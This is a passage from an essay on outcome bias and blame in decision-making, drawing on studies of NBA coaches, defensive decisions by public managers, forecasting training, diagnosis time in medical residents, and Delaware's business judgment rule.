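Sport gives a cleaner test of whether people react to luck, because the score shows how close a team came to winning. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied how professional basketball coaches changed their strategy from game to game. Price, describing the results in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, reports that across more than 20,000 NBA games, coaches were 17 percent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had won almost the same share of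 their previous five games, and they went on to win almost the same share of their next five.

Coaches also reacted to their opponents' free throws, which are undefended shots that a coach can hardly influence. A team faces about 25 in a game. If the opponents made 80 percent instead of 70, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but it is good evidence that coaches react to luck. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) had already found that professional football coaches revise their strategy more often after narrow losses.

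The changes seem to make results worse. *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, an article from BYU, the economists' university, reports that in their model the hasty changes lead to about one extra loss per team each season. That is a modest effect, since NBA teams normally play 82 games before the playoffs. Coaches also change too little after a narrow win, especially when their team should have won easily, so judging by results preserves some bad line-ups as well as breaking up good ones.

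Whether abandoning failed policies does harm on average depends on how many of them were good. If policies failed at the same rates as the decisions in the earlier hospital example, dropping every failed policy would discard 80 good ones along with 60 bad ones. This would do harm overall if losing a good policy does more than three-quarters as much harm as dropping a bad one does good. Abandoning failed policies does no harm overall if most of them were bad, so the claim that abandonment makes results worse isn't always true.

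Giving up even a real bias can do harm if it was offsetting another one. *Some potential dangers of rationality training*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares this to a computer program in which one bug reverses a list and a second bug reverses it back, so fixing only one leaves the list reversed.

Suppose a project costs 40 and has a 50 percent chance of returning 100. It gains 60 or loses 40, so its expected value is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. A manager who knows the true odds but gives losses twice their proper weight will reject it, because 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80 = −10. If the manager also overestimates the chance of success at 60 percent, the manager will accept it, because 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 80 = 4. Training that corrected only the optimism would make this manager turn down a good project. Some people in the discussion replied that both errors should be corrected. The discussion includes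 no data on how often biases cancel out. A manager who is both optimistic and afraid of losses will also accept some bad projects.

### Defensive decisions in organizations

People may avoid a risk because they expect others to blame them if it goes badly. Someone makes a defensive decision when, to protect themselves, they reject the option they think is best for the organization. For example, a manager who has already decided what to do might hire a consulting firm to recommend it, so the firm can take the blame if things go wrong.

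Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked each how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty percent of the managers reported at least one such decision, and 17 percent said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team treated failure as something to learn from and didn't look for someone to blame. The correlation was −0.31, so differences in how teams treated failure accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in the number of defensive decisions they reported. The survey can't show which caused which, and the same people described both their teams and their decisions.

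The true rate could be higher or lower than the survey suggests. Managers may not want to admit to defensive decisions, even anonymously. But the question began by telling them that decisions in organizations are frequently defensive, which may have encouraged them to report some.

The managers' examples don't fit the argument about abandoned policies very well. Of 298 usable examples, 35 percent were about avoiding conflict and 19 percent about giving in to superiors. One manager didn't move a senior colleague who was damaging the team, because doing so would have caused a confrontation. That decision was defensive, but the manager wasn't turning down a sound gamble for fear it would fail.

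A later experiment gives better evidence of cause. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organization. The managers made more defensive decisions when the scenario combined a team where it was unsafe to speak up or admit mistakes with a leader who wasn't open and genuine. A genuine leader made up for an unsafe team. The researchers put the organization's lost opportunities at 10.8 percent of its annual revenue, which they call a first estimate.

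These studies of doctors, coaches and managers show how people react to bad outcomes or the prospect of blame, but they do not isolate the effect of the word "bias". The Ontario doctors prescribed less warfarin without needing to be told they had been biased. To test the word's effect, researchers could show doctors the same failed decision with the same facts about the risks, and tell only half of them that it showed a cognitive bias. They would then need to compare how the two groups treated later patients, and determine whether any change was a reasonable adjustment or an overcorrection.

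### Training that names errors

If naming errors generally discouraged good decisions, training that warns people about biases should make their decisions worse. The best evidence against this comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

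In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to receive no training, training in imagining future scenarios, or training in probabilistic reasoning. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to project trends forward. It also warned them about overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect. The table gives average Brier scores for the first year, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible:

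| | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Working alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| In a team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Forecasters with the probability training did better throughout. Scenario training also helped, but less. The gains from the probability course were modest, roughly the difference between always giving the right answer to a two-option question a 55 percent chance, which scores about 0.40, and always giving it 58 percent, which scores about 0.36 (lower scores are better). But the training took less than an hour and still helped months later. In the second year, trained forecasters were again more accurate overall, although trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of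 a question (0.40 against 0.38).

Mellers and colleagues report that the training improved both calibration and resolution, which measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Friedman's two-minute warning about overconfidence, by contrast, mainly made officials less sure of everything. The longer course may have worked better because it also taught people what to do instead, including rules of thumb such as averaging. Its success shows that people can hear their errors named and still make better judgements, but not that naming biases helps by itself, because everyone who heard the warnings also learned the methods.

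Doctors are often told to slow down to avoid bias. Staal, Alsma and colleagues tested the idea behind this advice, that quick thinking leads to errors, in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021). They asked 117 medical residents in the Netherlands and the United States to diagnose eight written cases and timed each diagnosis. The residents averaged 115 seconds on cases they got right and 129 seconds on cases they got wrong. The researchers compared each resident's right answers with their own wrong ones, so the difference isn't just due to better doctors being faster.

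This finding counts against treating speed as a sign of faulty reasoning. But it doesn't show that slowing down is useless, because the researchers measured how long residents took and didn't assign them more or less time. Residents rated the cases they got right as less complex, so hard cases may have caused both the delays and the errors. Some residents might have made more mistakes on those cases if they had hurried.

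Staal and colleagues also tried to create availability bias by first showing residents similar cases with other diagnoses. The attempt failed, so they couldn't properly compare biased errors with other errors. In a rough comparison, wrong answers that matched an earlier case took 115 seconds, the same as right answers, while other wrong answers took 136 seconds. If more research confirms this, errors from availability bias may take no longer than right answers, even though errors in general do.

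Telling doctors to slow down only when they are unsure may not work either. Residents were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but residents with higher average confidence were hardly more accurate than their colleagues.

### Protecting good decisions that might fail

Daniel Kahneman blamed hindsight for some of the caution that critics might attribute to bias labels. In his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he argued that people who expect their decisions to be judged in hindsight become extremely reluctant to take risks and follow standard procedures because these are hard to criticize. Doctors who feared lawsuits, for example, ordered more tests and chose conventional treatments even when these were unlikely to help. He added that reckless people are rewarded in hindsight when their gambles happen to succeed. If people are judged by outcomes regardless of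 how carefully they decided, they have little reason to put effort into deciding well.

American company law protects against this with the business judgment rule. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors informed themselves before a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed that it would benefit the company. Shareholders who sue after a loss have to overcome that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in gathering information. If they can't, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise.

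In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court gave two main reasons for this restraint. A court can't easily reconstruct years later what directors faced when they had to decide quickly with incomplete information. Shareholders can also spread their risk over many companies, so they usually want directors to take good gambles. Suppose a project has an equal chance of gaining $30 million or losing $20 million. Shareholders who own parts of many such projects will profit almost every year, but directors who had to repay the losses and received none of the gains would reject them all.

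Under the rule, a court can also condemn a decision that seemed to turn out well. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in approving the company's sale. The price was far above what the shares were trading for, but the directors had approved the sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement or studying what the company was worth.

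This protection leaves shareholders to bear the losses from some decisions that an outsider could have recognized as foolish at the time. A rule about procedure also encourages directors to create evidence of procedure, such as by paying a bank to say that a price is fair. The bank's opinion may improve the decision, or it may just give directors someone to blame, as hiring consultants can. After the Trans Union case, Delaware went further and let companies free their directors from paying damages for carelessness, which removed a reason to be careful as well as a reason to be defensive.

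The argument about spreading risk is hard to apply to medicine. Shareholders can offset one company's losses with gains from others, but a patient can't make up for a fatal operation with other people's successful ones. Courts usually compare what a doctor did with what competent colleagues would have done. That standard protects doctors who follow common practice more than those who depart from it for good reasons.

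Hospitals and companies can also record decisions before they know the results. A useful record lists the options, the reasons for the choice, the probability of each important outcome and what would justify changing course. If a surgeon wrote down an 8 percent risk of death and explained why the operation was still worthwhile, a reviewer can't reasonably claim after the patient dies that the surgeon ignored the risk. The reviewer can still argue that 8 percent was too low or that the reasons were poor.

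Records also help people adjust a policy before they think of abandoning it. Suppose surgeons gave an 8 percent risk of death for each of 100 operations. If the estimates were right, there would be ten or more deaths about 28 percent of the time, so ten wouldn't be surprising. There would be 16 or more only about once in 200 times, so 16 deaths would suggest that the estimates were too low or the surgery was worse than it should have been. The hospital could then look for the patients whose risk it had misjudged, and perhaps keep operating on the others.

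Keeping records takes time, so it makes more sense for important or repeated decisions than for every choice in a busy emergency department. Lawyers may be able to use the records in court, which gives people a reason to write vaguely or leave out their doubts. Chang and colleagues' forecasting tournament showed that a persuasive explanation isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement.

People can also protect themselves by exaggerating the risks they write down. A surgeon who recorded a 30 percent risk of death for every patient would rarely seem too optimistic, but might frighten some patients out of operations they needed. To catch this, the hospital has to check whether patients do much better than predicted, as well as much worse.
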